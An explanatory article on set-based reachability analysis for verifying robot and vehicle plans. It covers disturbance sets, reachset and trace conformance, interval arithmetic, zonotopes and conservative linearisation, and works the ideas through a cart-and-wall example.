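# Checking plans against world models with bounded disturbance sets

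## What does it mean to check a plan against every outcome in a set?

An automated system that plans ahead, such as a self-driving car or a warehouse robot, has to predict what its actions will do, and the prediction is always a little wrong. Wind, worn tyres and physics that the designers left out all make the real outcome differ from the predicted one. One response is to bound the error and accept only plans that stay safe for every error within that bound. One program, the planner, proposes a plan, in the simplest case a finite sequence of actions. A second program, the checker, computes every state the system could reach under that plan and accepts the plan only if none of those states is dangerous.

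Separating the planner from the checker means that only the checker has to be correct. The planner may use rules of thumb, random search or a neural network, and a bad proposal wastes time but does not make the system unsafe. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan built such a checker for an automated car and tested it on a Cadillac at Carnegie Mellon University. The car switches to a new plan only after the checker has approved it, and otherwise keeps following its current plan. They note that the checker works with any trajectory planner.

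The idea comes partly from control theory and partly from computer science. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) assumed only that each disturbance lies in a known, bounded set, instead of treating disturbances as random variables, as was usual. They looked for controllers that keep a system inside a prescribed "tube" of states under the worst combination of disturbances. The intended uses included chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry. In the early 1980s, computer scientists began work on model checking, the automatic proof that a system with discrete states meets a requirement. Many model-checking algorithms work by finding which states the system can reach. According to *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021), the extension to continuous motion sped up in the 1990s, and the first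 tools for nontrivial cases followed in the early 2000s.

### The model and its reachable sets

Let x(k) be the state of the system at step k, for instance a position and a speed, and let u(k) be the action that the plan prescribes for that step. The world model is then

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k), with w(k) in W.

The function f is the nominal model, which predicts a single next state. The disturbance w(k) accounts for any error in that prediction, and the disturbance set W contains all the values that w(k) may take. The model places no other restriction on w(k), so it may stay constant throughout the plan, change sign at every step or depend on the state. Bertsekas and Rhodes treat "Nature" as an opponent who picks each disturbance after seeing the control action. This is pessimistic, because real disturbances such as gusts of wind aren't chosen to make a drone crash, but a plan that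 works against this opponent works for every sequence of disturbances drawn from W.

Sensors have errors, so the starting state is uncertain as well; call the set of possible starting states X0. The reachable set R(k) contains all the states that the modelled system can be in at step k. It follows from a recursion:

R(0) = X0

R(k+1) = all values of f(x, u(k)) + w, with x in R(k) and w in W.

The union of these sets over the whole time span is the reachable tube. If the system moves continuously, the tube must also cover the moments between time steps, because a car that is clear of an obstacle at two successive steps may have passed through it in between.

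A checker can rarely compute the exact reachable set R(k). Althoff and colleagues point out that for many kinds of systems, including some with very simple dynamics, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. The checker therefore uses an over-approximation S(k), a set that contains all of R(k) and possibly more. S(k) usually has a convenient shape, such as a box.

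### The acceptance rule, and why a larger set will do

The unsafe set U contains the states that the system must never enter. The checker accepts a plan of N steps if S(k) and U have no state in common for any k from 0 to N. U may change over time. For a car in traffic, Althoff and Dolan compute the area of road that the car's body might cover in each short interval and the area that other vehicles might cover. They accept the plan if the two areas don't overlap in any interval and the car stays on the drivable area. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a system's outputs.

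To prove that the rule works, suppose the checker accepts the plan, and take any sequence of states x(0), ..., x(N) that the model allows under it. Each x(k) lies in R(k) by definition, and R(k) lies inside S(k). Since S(k) shares no state with U, x(k) is not in U.

Enlarging the disturbance set is just as harmless. Let W' contain W, and let R'(k) be the reachable sets computed with W' from the same X0. If R(k) lies inside R'(k), then every point of R(k+1) has the form f(x, u(k)) + w with x in R'(k) and w in W', so it also lies in R'(k+1). By induction, R(k) lies inside R'(k) at every step, and a plan that passes with W' would also pass an exact check with W. Rounding up an uncertain bound or enlarging an uncertain set therefore won't cause the checker to accept a plan that is unsafe in the model.

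A checker is sound if it never accepts a plan that fails for at least one outcome in the set. This guarantee covers only the model. It extends to the real system only under the containment assumption, which is that the model allows every relevant behaviour of the real system.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart on a straight track starts within 0.05 m of position zero, and the plan is to move it 1 m in each of five steps. A wall stands at 5.8 m. The nominal model gives the next position as x + u, where x is the current position and u is the planned move, but in each step the cart may travel up to e metres too far or too short. Because the cart only rolls forward, only its positions at the ends of the steps need checking. After k steps, the cart is between k − 0.05 − ke and k + 0.05 + ke.

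| Step | Reachable set, error at most 0.1 m | Reachable set, error at most 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.05, 0.05] | [−0.05, 0.05] |
| 1 | [0.85, 1.15] | [0.75, 1.25] |
| 2 | [1.75, 2.25] | [1.55, 2.45] |
| 3 | [2.65, 3.35] | [2.35, 3.65] |
| 4 | [3.55, 4.45] | [3.15, 4.85] |
| 5 | [4.45, 5.55] | [3.95, 6.05] |

If the error is at most 0.1 m per step, the cart ends somewhere in [4.45, 5.55], at least 0.25 m short of the wall at 5.8 m, and the checker accepts the plan. If the error can reach 0.2 m, the cart ends somewhere in [3.95, 6.05] and the checker rejects the plan, although only the interval after the fifth step extends past the wall. For an error bound of e metres per step, the far end of the last interval is 5.05 + 5e, which is short of the wall when e is below 0.15 and touches it when e is exactly 0.15.

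### What a rejection proves

A rejected plan may still be safe, because the overlap between S(k) and U may contain only states that no behaviour of the model ever reaches. *Power System CBFs*, a 2026 paper on electricity grids, calls its certificate "sound and one-sided" for this reason, and *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) treats wrong verdicts on safe systems as the tolerable kind of error. Proving a plan unsafe requires a concrete run that ends in U or an under-approximation, which is a set containing only states the system can reach. The algorithm in *Safety Model Checking with Complementary Approximations* (2016) keeps both over-approximations and under-approximations because its test for safety remains valid with over-approximated sets, but its test for unsafety does not.

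The cart's intervals are exact, but its rejection also proves little. Under the 0.2 m bound, the cart hits the wall only if the starting offset and the five errors add up to at least 0.8 m out of a possible 1.05 m. This can happen in the model but may never happen with the real cart. If the true error never exceeds 0.1 m and someone doubled that figure to be careful, the plan was safe and the checker made a false rejection. The extent to which the checker's set exceeds what can really happen is called conservatism.

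### Why not simulate?

A simulation of the nominal model puts the cart at 5.00 m, well clear of the wall. The result is the same for any error bound, so it does not show whether the plan is acceptable under a particular bound.

Sampling many runs with random errors does better but can still miss collisions. Suppose each error is drawn independently and uniformly from the range allowed by the 0.2 m bound, and the starting position is drawn the same way from its own range. Then about one run in 3,200 hits the wall, and a batch of 1,000 runs has roughly a 73% chance of showing no collision. If the distribution is right, knowing this collision rate is arguably more useful than knowing only that the plan was rejected. But if an oversized wheel adds 0.2 m to every step, the cart hits the wall on every run, and samples drawn with independent errors give almost no indication of this. The reachable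 set covers the oversized wheel even if nobody anticipated it, because a constant error of 0.2 m is one of the sequences that W permits.

For some systems, it is enough to simulate only the extreme cases. The cart needs a single run, with the start and all the errors at their upper limits, because its final position rises with each of them. In general, Althoff and Dolan calculate, the number of runs is two to the power of the number of state variables, inputs and parameters, so ten such quantities require 1,024 runs. Even those runs hold each input constant, so they miss fluctuating inputs that can set off a resonance. In a nonlinear system, the worst outcome may not come from extreme values at all. Simulation is still the better tool for finding faults, because one run that ends in the unsafe set proves that the plan can fail in the model, which a rejection by the set-based check does not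 prove.

### Plans with and without feedback

The cart's plan so far is open-loop: it fixes every action in advance, and the cart carries on regardless of where it has got to. Errors then pile up. Most real systems steer back towards the intended path, and for them a plan is a reference trajectory together with a controller that follows it. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) uses a common form of such a controller,

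u(k) = v(k) + K(x(k) − z(k)),

where z(k) is the planned state, v(k) the planned action and K a gain that sets how strongly the system reacts to a deviation.

With K = −0.5, the cart corrects half of its current deviation in each step before the new error is added. Under the 0.2 m bound, the deviation can reach 0.225 m after one step, 0.3125 m after two and about 0.39 m after five, and it never exceeds 0.4 m however long the plan runs. The cart now ends in [4.61, 5.39], so the checker accepts the plan it rejected before, with the same errors and the same wall. This assumes that the cart measures its position exactly. A sensor that may be off by 0.1 m adds up to 0.05 m of error to each step, which moves the far end of the last interval to about 5.49 m. The checker therefore has to analyse the whole loop, including the controller and its sensor noise.

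*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a formula for how fast the sets grow. Let d be the largest error in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states. After n steps the deviation can reach

d (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1).

The accumulated error stays bounded if L is below 1 and may grow geometrically if L is above 1. At L = 1, as in the open-loop cart, the bound after n steps is nd, so it grows linearly. In the paper's drone model, L is only 1.05, yet a one-step error bound of 0.151 grows to about 9.41 after 29 steps. The 30-step horizon was a compromise between looking further ahead and keeping the sets usable.

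Feedback can make this growth worse. With K = −2.5, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove, and after five steps the cart may be 3 m from where it should be, compared with 1.05 m without feedback.

Althoff and Dolan argue against replacing the computation with a fixed margin around the reference trajectory, because the deviation depends too much on the manoeuvre. It can easily exceed a metre in a hard swerve, but even a smaller margin would stop a car from creeping through a narrow gap between parked vehicles, which it can do safely. Their earlier paper, *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, tests the computation on a swerve. A pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car travelling at about 15 m/s, and the car brakes and steers around the pedestrian with a lateral acceleration of up to 0.8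 g while another vehicle approaches. With position measurements off by up to 8 cm and an uncertain starting state, the computed set for the controlled car stayed within the road and clear of the oncoming vehicle.

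## What must be true of the model if it need not be accurate?

Suppose the real cart has a slightly oversized wheel and rolls 0.08 m too far in every step. Starting from zero, it is at 1.08, 2.16, 3.24, 4.32 and 5.40 m after the five steps, while the nominal model predicts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m. Every prediction is wrong, the last one by 0.40 m, but the checker's verdict is still correct because it only requires the cart to be somewhere in the computed interval. Under the bound of 0.1 m, the interval for the fifth step is [4.45, 5.55], which contains the cart's final position. The four earlier positions also lie inside their own intervals.

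With a drift of 0.18 m, the cart's first step takes it to 1.18 m, past the first interval's upper limit of 1.15 m, and its fifth would take it to 5.90 m, 10 cm past the wall. A certificate issued for 0.1 m does not apply to this cart. The calculation behind it is correct, but it proved that errors of up to 0.1 m cannot bring the cart to the wall, and this cart's errors are larger.

With a drift of 0.12 m, the cart leaves the computed intervals at the third step, reaching 3.36 m when the upper bound is 3.35 m, but it still stops at 5.60 m, short of the wall. The plan was safe only by luck, because the checker would also have accepted it with the wall at 5.58 m, and the cart would then have hit the wall.

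The model must satisfy the containment assumption, which means it must allow everything the real system does. In *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, Rausch and Oehlerking (2018) stress that a verification result is always relative to the model. The link between model and system therefore needs a separate argument. They call a formal version of this link a conformance relation. Their survey of these relations, later published as *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), sorts them into five classes. Three of the relations matter here.

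### Reachset, trace and simulation conformance

All three relations compare the real system and the model under the same inputs, which for the cart are the planned moves. An output is something measurable, such as the cart's position, and a trace is the sequence of outputs from one run. Let Y(k, u) be the set of possible outputs at step k under the input sequence u, and let T(u) be the set of possible traces under u.

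Reachset conformance: for every u and every k, Y(k, u) of the real system lies inside Y(k, u) of the model.

Trace conformance: for every u, T(u) of the real system lies inside T(u) of the model.

Simulation conformance: the same inclusion as for traces, but each trace now records the internal state as well as the output.

*Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) gave the first of these definitions, formalising a test that Althoff and Dolan had used. The definition of simulation conformance follows *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026). Checking simulation conformance requires measurements of the full state, which engineers often have only when the "real system" is itself a detailed simulator.

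| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset | Every output possible at each step | Safety properties, and temporal properties phrased in terms of reachable sets |
| Trace | Every complete sequence of outputs | Also properties of order and timing, such as "two steps after an overshoot, the cart is back within 5 cm of its path" |
| Simulation | Every complete sequence of states and outputs | Also properties of the internal state |

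Simulation conformance implies trace conformance, which implies reachset conformance. If the model is deterministic, reachset and trace conformance are equivalent, because the model has only one trace for each input and the real system must follow it exactly. Containment therefore requires perfect accuracy when W is reduced to zero.

Some relations tolerate a fixed distance between real and predicted outputs instead of requiring containment. Properties of the model then carry over to the real system only in a weakened form. In an example from Rausch and Oehlerking, the model's velocity stays above 10 between times 1 and 3, but the real velocity is guaranteed only to stay above 10 − ε between times 1 + τ and 3 − τ, where ε is the tolerated error in the output and τ the tolerated error in time. A fixed distance also has to be large enough for the worst moment of the plan, a drawback it shares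 with the fixed margins that Althoff and Dolan rejected.

### Why step-by-step containment admits impossible trajectories

Reachset conformance compares outputs one step at a time, so it does not check which output followed which. Lützow and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum hanging at rest with no torque applied. The only uncertainty is a disturbance in the first step, which shifts the angle by +a or −a. In their discrete-time model, the angular velocity is still zero after that step, so the second angle equals the first. The possible traces are (a, a) and (−a, −a).

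The set of possible angles is {−a, a} at both steps. A step-by-step test checks only whether each angle is in that set, so the sequence (a, −a) passes even though the model cannot produce it. If a real pendulum swung from a to −a, the model would be reachset-conformant for that run but not trace-conformant.

A model can satisfy one of the two relations without satisfying the other. In an example from Roehm and colleagues, the real system produces sine waves of amplitude 0.5, and the model produces only constant outputs, anywhere between −1 and 1. The real output always lies in the model's reachable set, so checking the model correctly shows that the output never exceeds 1. But checking the model would also show that the output never changes, which is false of every run of the system.

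A model this crude can still be the better choice for checking plans. Suppose the cart moves exactly as commanded, except that an oily patch between 2.2 m and 2.8 m can make it slide up to 0.25 m too far. The cart crosses the patch in its third step and is then between 2.95 and 3.30 m, inside the interval [2.65, 3.35] that the checker computed for errors of at most 0.1 m. Its later positions are also inside their intervals. For this plan the 0.1 m model is therefore reachset-conformant, although none of its runs contains a slide of 0.25 m. Trace conformance would require an error bound of 0.25 m. Because the model applies the same bound at every step, the last interval would extend to 6.30 m, and the checker would reject a safe plan.

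The weaker relation has to be established again when feedback is added. With the correction K = −0.5 from the previous section, the model under the 0.1 m bound keeps the cart within about 0.18 m of its path at the third step. A slide of 0.25 m now falls outside the reachable set, although neither the cart nor W has changed. Open-loop containment held only because the model's errors built up over several steps, and feedback removes most of that build-up. Trace conformance still holds with feedback if it holds for all input sequences and the controller acts only on the outputs, because a model run that matches the real outputs at every step also receives the same corrections.

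### Safety transfers exactly when reachset conformance holds

Let B(k) be the set of forbidden outputs at step k, the counterpart of the unsafe set U. Roehm and colleagues proved in 2016 that reachset conformance is sufficient for safety to transfer from the model to the real system. If the model's reachable set at step k contains every possible output of the real system and no output in B(k), then the real system cannot produce an output in B(k) at that step.

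Roehm, Rausch and Althoff (2022), in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems*, added the converse, that the model is reachset conformant if every safety property of the model also holds for the real system. B(k) can be chosen as everything outside the model's reachable set at step k. The model avoids this set by construction, so by assumption the real system avoids it too. Every real output therefore lies inside the model's reachable set, which is the definition of reachset conformance.

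Collision avoidance thus doesn't need a stronger relation, and a weaker one would fail for some arrangement of obstacles. A weaker relation may be enough for one particular arrangement, as it was for the cart that drifted 0.12 m per step, which broke containment but still missed the wall. If the obstacles never move, comparing the unions of the reachable sets over the whole time span is also enough. Rausch and Oehlerking call this relation weak reachset conformance. But engineers who build a model for a car don't know which obstacles it will meet, so they need the relation that works for all of them.

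The safety guarantee also depends on how the reachable sets are computed. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, point out that engineers may compare measurements with an over-approximation of the model's reachable set because they cannot compute the exact set. Safety then transfers to the real system only if the checker later uses the same algorithm or one that over-approximates more. Suppose a loose algorithm gave [4.35, 5.65] for the cart's last step, and the engineers declared the model conformant because this interval contained a measured position of 5.62 m. If the checker then used a more precise algorithm that returned [4.45, 5.55], it would exclude a position the cart is known to reach, and its guarantee would no longer hold.

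### Twenty runs of an automated car

The 2022 paper also applied the relation to a real Volkswagen Passat that the German Aerospace Center had equipped for automated driving. The car performed a single lane change, a double lane change, a faster double lane change and a slalom, five times each at 10 m/s. The runs averaged about 14 seconds and covered around 3 km in total. The researchers estimated the position sensor's error at 5 cm.

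Roehm and colleagues modelled the whole feedback loop by combining a standard single-track vehicle model with the car's tracking controller. The model had three uncertain terms, which acted on the forward position, the sideways position and the heading. They searched for the smallest bounds on these terms for which the reachable sets contained the measurements. The resulting sets measured at most 0.22 m laterally and 0.47 m longitudinally. They judged this good enough for all the driving tasks they considered, and noted that a lateral uncertainty of more than 0.5 m, for example, might put the car in the next lane.

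The result shows that a fairly simple model can contain the behaviour of a real car without being too vague to use. It is weak evidence that the model contains the car's behaviour in general, because the researchers chose the bounds to fit these twenty runs. They recommend more data for real applications, but no number of runs could prove that the model always contains the car's behaviour. As Lützow and Althoff note, a finite set of samples allows engineers to check conformance only for those samples.

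### What a correct error bound leaves open

Even if someone knew for certain that the cart's error never exceeds 0.1 m per step, the cart could still crash after the checker accepted its plan.

Containment can fail because the set of starting states, X0, is wrong. If the system starts at 0.5 m because someone pushed it there, a drift of 0.08 m per step takes it past 5.8 m on the fifth step, even though the disturbance at every step stays within W.

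The cart might also carry out different actions from the ones the checker examined. If a communication fault makes the motor repeat a command, the cart makes a sixth move and runs into the wall even without drift. All three conformance relations compare the system and the model under the same inputs, and Rausch and Oehlerking add that the real system has to conform only for inputs that the model covers. The disturbance set can include small execution errors, such as the deviations from planned torque that the pendulum model of Lützow and colleagues allows, but a repeated or missing command is too large an error to include.

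The unsafe set can be wrong even when containment holds. If the map is out of date and the wall is actually at 5.3 m, the cart with the 0.08 m drift hits it without leaving its computed intervals. In traffic, the unsafe set comes from predictions of what other road users will do, which need their own containment argument. Rausch and Oehlerking mention one such case, in which researchers tested a model of walking humans for reachset conformance.

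Omitted variables are often harmless, which is the method's main attraction. The model can leave out the wheel's wear, the slope of the floor and the draught from an open door if their combined effect on the cart's position fits inside W. An omission becomes dangerous when its effect is too large, as when a second cart rams the first, or when it concerns something the model does not describe, such as a crate that topples off while the cart is exactly where it should be. The checker has no output for the crate, so no property of the crate can carry over from the model to the real system.

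A large W can still have the wrong shape. In one version of the pendulum model, Lützow and colleagues let disturbances act on the angular velocity and the sensor reading but not directly on the angle. The next angle in the model then always equals the current angle plus the velocity times the step length. If the measured states violate this equation even once, simulation conformance is impossible, however large the disturbances on the velocity and the sensor. Letting a disturbance act on the angle itself fixes this.

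A bound also holds only for the conditions it was stated for. A W measured on a dry track does not cover ice. Lützow and colleagues derive probabilistic guarantees from data, but these hold only if later use follows the same distribution as the data, and they apply to the measured quantities rather than the true ones. In their study of an industrial robot, they filtered fast fluctuations out of the recorded joint signals, so the guarantees would not cover a brief jolt that the filter had removed, even if safety depended on it.

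### How much weaker is the assumption?

Containment is a much weaker requirement than exact prediction. If the cart's drift is constant, the nominal model is exact only when the drift is zero, while the model with the 0.1 m bound contains every drift from −0.1 to 0.1 m. A model can contain the behavior of a physical machine even though it almost never predicts that behavior exactly.

Lützow and colleagues observe that classical methods fit a model by minimising its average prediction error, which does not bound how far the real system can deviate. A model of the cart that is off by 1 cm per step on 999 runs and by 30 cm per step on the thousandth is very accurate on average, but it violates containment under the 0.1 m bound. A cruder model with a larger W might satisfy containment. Containment therefore requires rough knowledge of the worst behaviour rather than precise knowledge of typical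 behaviour, which may well be harder to get because the worst cases are usually rare.

A large enough W makes the assumption true, but the model then becomes useless. If the cart may be off by 3 m in each step, hardly anything it does could contradict the model. But the checker then rejects even a plan to stand still, because under the model the cart could be at 6.05 m after two steps. Rausch and Oehlerking likewise note that models that permit all kinds of behaviour conform to almost any observation but give results too conservative to be of much use.

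A claim that the model contains reality therefore means little unless we also know which plans pass under that model. The cart's five-step plan passes only with an error bound below 0.15 m. If the cart's worst error is 0.08 m, any bound of at least 0.08 m and below 0.15 m is true and allows the plan to pass. If the worst error is 0.18 m, no true bound allows the plan to pass, and it should be rejected because the cart might drift by that much in every step. A shorter plan that stops after four steps, at about 4 m, passes with any bound below about 0.44 m, so someone who knows the cart's error only roughly can still use the checker by choosing a less demanding plan.

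## How do intervals and zonotopes enclose every outcome of a plan?

So far the cart's state has been a single number, its position, so each step of the check only moved the two ends of an interval. Most systems need several numbers. Suppose the checker also tracks the cart's speed. In each one-second step, the cart's position changes by its speed times one second and its speed stays constant, apart from disturbances of up to 0.1 m in position and 0.05 m/s in speed. The cart starts within 0.05 m of zero, at a speed between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s.

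Interval arithmetic does this calculation with a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. To add intervals, it adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. The new position therefore lies in

[−0.05, 0.05] + [0.9, 1.1] + [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.75, 1.25]

and the new speed in [0.85, 1.15]. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their end points. With such rules a program can evaluate most formulas on a whole box of states at once, provided it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

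For a linear model, x(k+1) = Mx(k) + w(k), the whole step fits into one formula. If the current box has centre c and half-widths r, and W is a box around zero with half-widths w, then the next box has centre Mc and half-widths

|M| r + w,

where |M| is the matrix M without its minus signs.

The new box contains every state the model can reach, but it loses the connection between position and speed. A cart that ends the step at 1.15 m/s must have started it at 1.1 m/s, so its position is now at least 0.95 m. The box still includes a cart at 0.75 m moving at 1.15 m/s. The same loss occurs when a formula contains a variable twice. For x between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25, but multiplying the intervals for x and 1 − x, both [0, 1], gives [0, 1].

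### The wrapping effect

These losses can compound from step to step. For example, the state of an undisturbed mass on a spring moves in a circle when its position is plotted against its velocity on suitably scaled axes. If each step lasts an eighth of an oscillation, the state turns by 45 degrees per step. Suppose the starting states form a square from −1 to 1 along both axes.

After one 45-degree step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of √2, or about 1.41. At the next step, interval arithmetic rotates this whole box, including the corners that the true set never reached, and draws another box around the result. The half-width grows by a factor of √2 at each step and reaches 32 after ten steps. The true set has then rotated 450 degrees, a full turn and a quarter, so it coincides with the original square, and the box's area is 1,024 times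 too large.

This growth is called the wrapping effect, and shorter time steps make it worse here. A turn by a small angle θ multiplies the box's half-width by cos θ + sin θ, so covering the same 450 degrees in 100 turns multiplies it by about 1,430. That factor approaches 2,576 as the steps shrink further.

### Zonotopes turn without growing

A zonotope can turn along with the set it encloses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, use zonotopes to check fixed sequences of robot actions, and they credit the definition to a 1998 paper by Kühn on avoiding the wrapping effect. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, ..., gₚ, its generators. It contains every point

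c + β₁g₁ + ... + βₚgₚ, with each βᵢ between −1 and 1.

The starting square is centred at zero and has generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a third generator, such as (0.5, 0.5), would slide the square along its diagonal and sweep out a hexagon.

Write ⟨c, G⟩ for the zonotope whose generators are the columns of the matrix G. One step of a linear model needs two operations:

M⟨c, G⟩ = ⟨Mc, MG⟩

⟨c₁, G₁⟩ ⊕ ⟨c₂, G₂⟩ = ⟨c₁ + c₂, [G₁ G₂]⟩

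The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other. The recursion for R(k) uses it to add the disturbance set W. For zonotopes, multiplication by a matrix M and the Minkowski sum are both exact. Multiplying c + Gβ by M gives Mc + MGβ with the same β, and the sum puts the two generator lists side by side, so each set keeps its own βs.

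We can therefore turn the square by turning its generators. After one step they are about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and after ten they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which describe the original square.

Now add a disturbance of up to 0.1 along each axis at every step. Its box has the generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), so the list grows by two per step, from 2 generators at the start to 22 after ten steps. For a linear model, the reachable set is a sum of turned copies, as Althoff (2023) writes it in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*. After ten steps it is

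R(10) = M¹⁰X0 ⊕ W ⊕ MW ⊕ ... ⊕ M⁹W.

Five of the ten disturbance boxes are aligned with the axes and add 0.1 each to the half-width. The other five are turned 45 degrees and add about 0.14 each. The starting square adds 1, which brings the total to 2.21, the true half-width. Interval arithmetic gives 39.5 for the same ten steps.

### Order reduction

The list of generators grows with each step and eventually becomes unwieldy. A ten-dimensional system with a ten-dimensional disturbance box would have 10,010 generators after 1,000 steps. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension, so the two-dimensional zonotope above, with 22 generators, has order 11. Order reduction replaces a zonotope with one that contains it but has fewer generators.

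In the turning example, the checker can shorten the list of generators without changing the zonotope. The 22 generators point in only four directions, and the checker can merge parallel generators into one with their combined length. This leaves (1.5, 0), (0, 1.5) and two diagonal generators of length 0.5, which together describe an octagon. At most other turning angles, no two generators are parallel, so shortening the list makes the enclosure less precise.

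The usual method picks some generators and replaces them with the box around them. The box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries in that coordinate, and the box needs at most one generator per dimension. A widely used rule from Antoine Girard picks the generators with the smallest difference between the sum of their absolute entries and their largest absolute entry. This difference is zero for a generator along an axis, because boxing it changes nothing, and small for short generators.

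Boxing the octagon's two diagonal generators turns it into a square with a half-width of 2.21. The set gets no wider along the axes and its area grows by only about 5%, but the new corners lie 3.12 from the centre, where the octagon reached 2.62. The next turn rotates these corners onto the axes, so the half-width becomes 3.22 instead of 2.72. Order reduction therefore brings back some of the wrapping effect, and a checker that boxed all the generators at every step would be doing interval arithmetic.

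The number of generators a check needs depends on how closely the plan passes the danger. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes how verification tools performed on linear systems in an annual competition. One benchmark is a platoon of three vehicles that may lose radio contact at any time. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, verified the looser of two distance limits in 7.8 seconds with a zonotope order of 400. For the stricter limit, it used an order of 800 and time steps less than half as long, and took 25 seconds. In an electric brake benchmark, the tool JuliaReach succeeded with boxes (order 1) and took only 0.1 seconds on the simplest version.

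### Models that are not linear

A nonlinear function can bend a zonotope into a shape that is not a zonotope. In 2008, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss described a remedy called conservative linearisation. The checker replaces the function with a linear one and adds a bound on the resulting error to the disturbance.

The plan fixes the action at each step, so write f(x) for f(x, u(k)), and let the current set be S(k) = ⟨c, G⟩. By Taylor's theorem, the i-th component of f satisfies

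fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(c) + Jᵢ(x − c) + ½ (x − c)ᵀ Hᵢ(ξ) (x − c).

Jᵢ contains the first derivatives at the centre, and Hᵢ(ξ) the second derivatives at some point ξ between c and x. The position of ξ is unknown, but ξ must lie in the box around S(k). Let ρⱼ be the half-width of this box in coordinate j. Interval arithmetic supplies a number Bᵢⱼₗ that no second derivative of fᵢ with respect to coordinates j and l exceeds in size anywhere in the box. The last term is then at most

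qᵢ = ½ Σⱼ Σₗ Bᵢⱼₗ ρⱼ ρₗ

in either direction, and the next set is

S(k+1) = ⟨f(c), [JG diag(q)]⟩ ⊕ W.

Here diag(q) adds one generator of length qᵢ along each axis i. Huang and colleagues use this formula but replace the fixed W with a bound on the model's error, which they recompute for each set.

In continuous time, the remainder has to cover every state that the system passes through during the step, but those states depend on the remainder. According to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the competition's report on nonlinear systems (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), JuliaReach handles this by trying a remainder and testing whether it is consistent with the motion it allows. If the test fails, the tool enlarges the remainder or shortens the step.

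Some uncertainties fit badly into this scheme. In *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models*, Althoff and Dolan let the friction between tyres and a dry road vary between 0.8 and 1. Linearising with respect to friction as well gave much larger errors. Because friction multiplies the state in their model, they instead computed with a set of matrices, one for each possible friction value.

### When the error bound diverges

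The remainder grows with the square of the set's size, so a set that starts too large can feed its own growth. Consider the model

x(k+1) = ½ sin x(k) + w(k), with w(k) between −0.1 and 0.1.

It pulls every state towards zero, and the true reachable set shrinks. The table compares the computed half-widths for two starting sets centred on zero with the true half-width for the larger one.

| Step | Computed, start 1.5 | Computed, start 2 | True, start 2 |
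|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 3.66 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.25 | about 11,900 | 0.20 |

For a model with one state variable, the half-width r follows the rule

r(k+1) = |J| r(k) + ½ B r(k)² + w,

where w is now the largest disturbance. If J and B stay constant and |J| is below 1, the computed set remains bounded under two conditions. The disturbance w must be at most (1 − |J|)² / 2B, and the starting half-width must not exceed

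(1 − |J| + √((1 − |J|)² − 2Bw)) / B.

In the example, J and B are both 0.5, and the limit is about 1.77. A plan may still pass if the set starts above the limit, as long as the plan ends before the set grows too large.

The standard remedy is to split the starting set, because halving the half-widths cuts the remainder to a quarter. If the checker splits the interval from −2 to 2 at zero and linearises each half around its own centre, both halves lie within 1.05 of zero after one step, well below the limit. But halving a set along d coordinates produces 2ᵈ pieces, and each needs its own run. On a benchmark of two coupled oscillators, CORA split the starting set into 13 pieces and also had to shrink the reachable set at two points along the way. Geretti and colleagues report that the reachable set would otherwise "explode in size".

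The interval bound can also become infinite in a single step. The car model of Althoff and Dolan divides by the speed, so this happens as soon as the range of possible speeds includes zero. The checker of Huang and colleagues does not certify a plan when it cannot find a finite bound.

### Between time steps

For continuous motion, Althoff and Dolan enclose the states reached between two time steps. They start with the set of states at the first step and compute where the linearised motion would take it by the second step without any disturbance. They then form the convex hull of these two sets, which contains every straight line from a point in one to a point in the other. Finally, they enlarge the hull to account for disturbances and for real trajectories curving away from those straight lines.

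The allowance for curvature shrinks quickly with the time step. For a point moving around a circle of radius 1, the straight line joining the ends of a 45-degree arc passes up to 0.076 inside the circle. For a 4.5-degree arc, the largest gap is 0.0008, about a hundredth as much. Shorter steps therefore usually tighten a zonotope check, but the computation takes longer and needs more rounds of order reduction.

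### Testing for an obstacle

Suppose the unsafe set is everything behind a flat wall, where a·x is at least b for some vector a. Over a zonotope, the largest value of a·x is

a·c + |a·g₁| + ... + |a·gₚ|,

because each βᵢ can independently take whichever sign adds to the total. The plan clears the wall if this value is below b. For the octagon and a wall at 2.5 along the horizontal axis, the largest value is 2.21, so the set stays clear.

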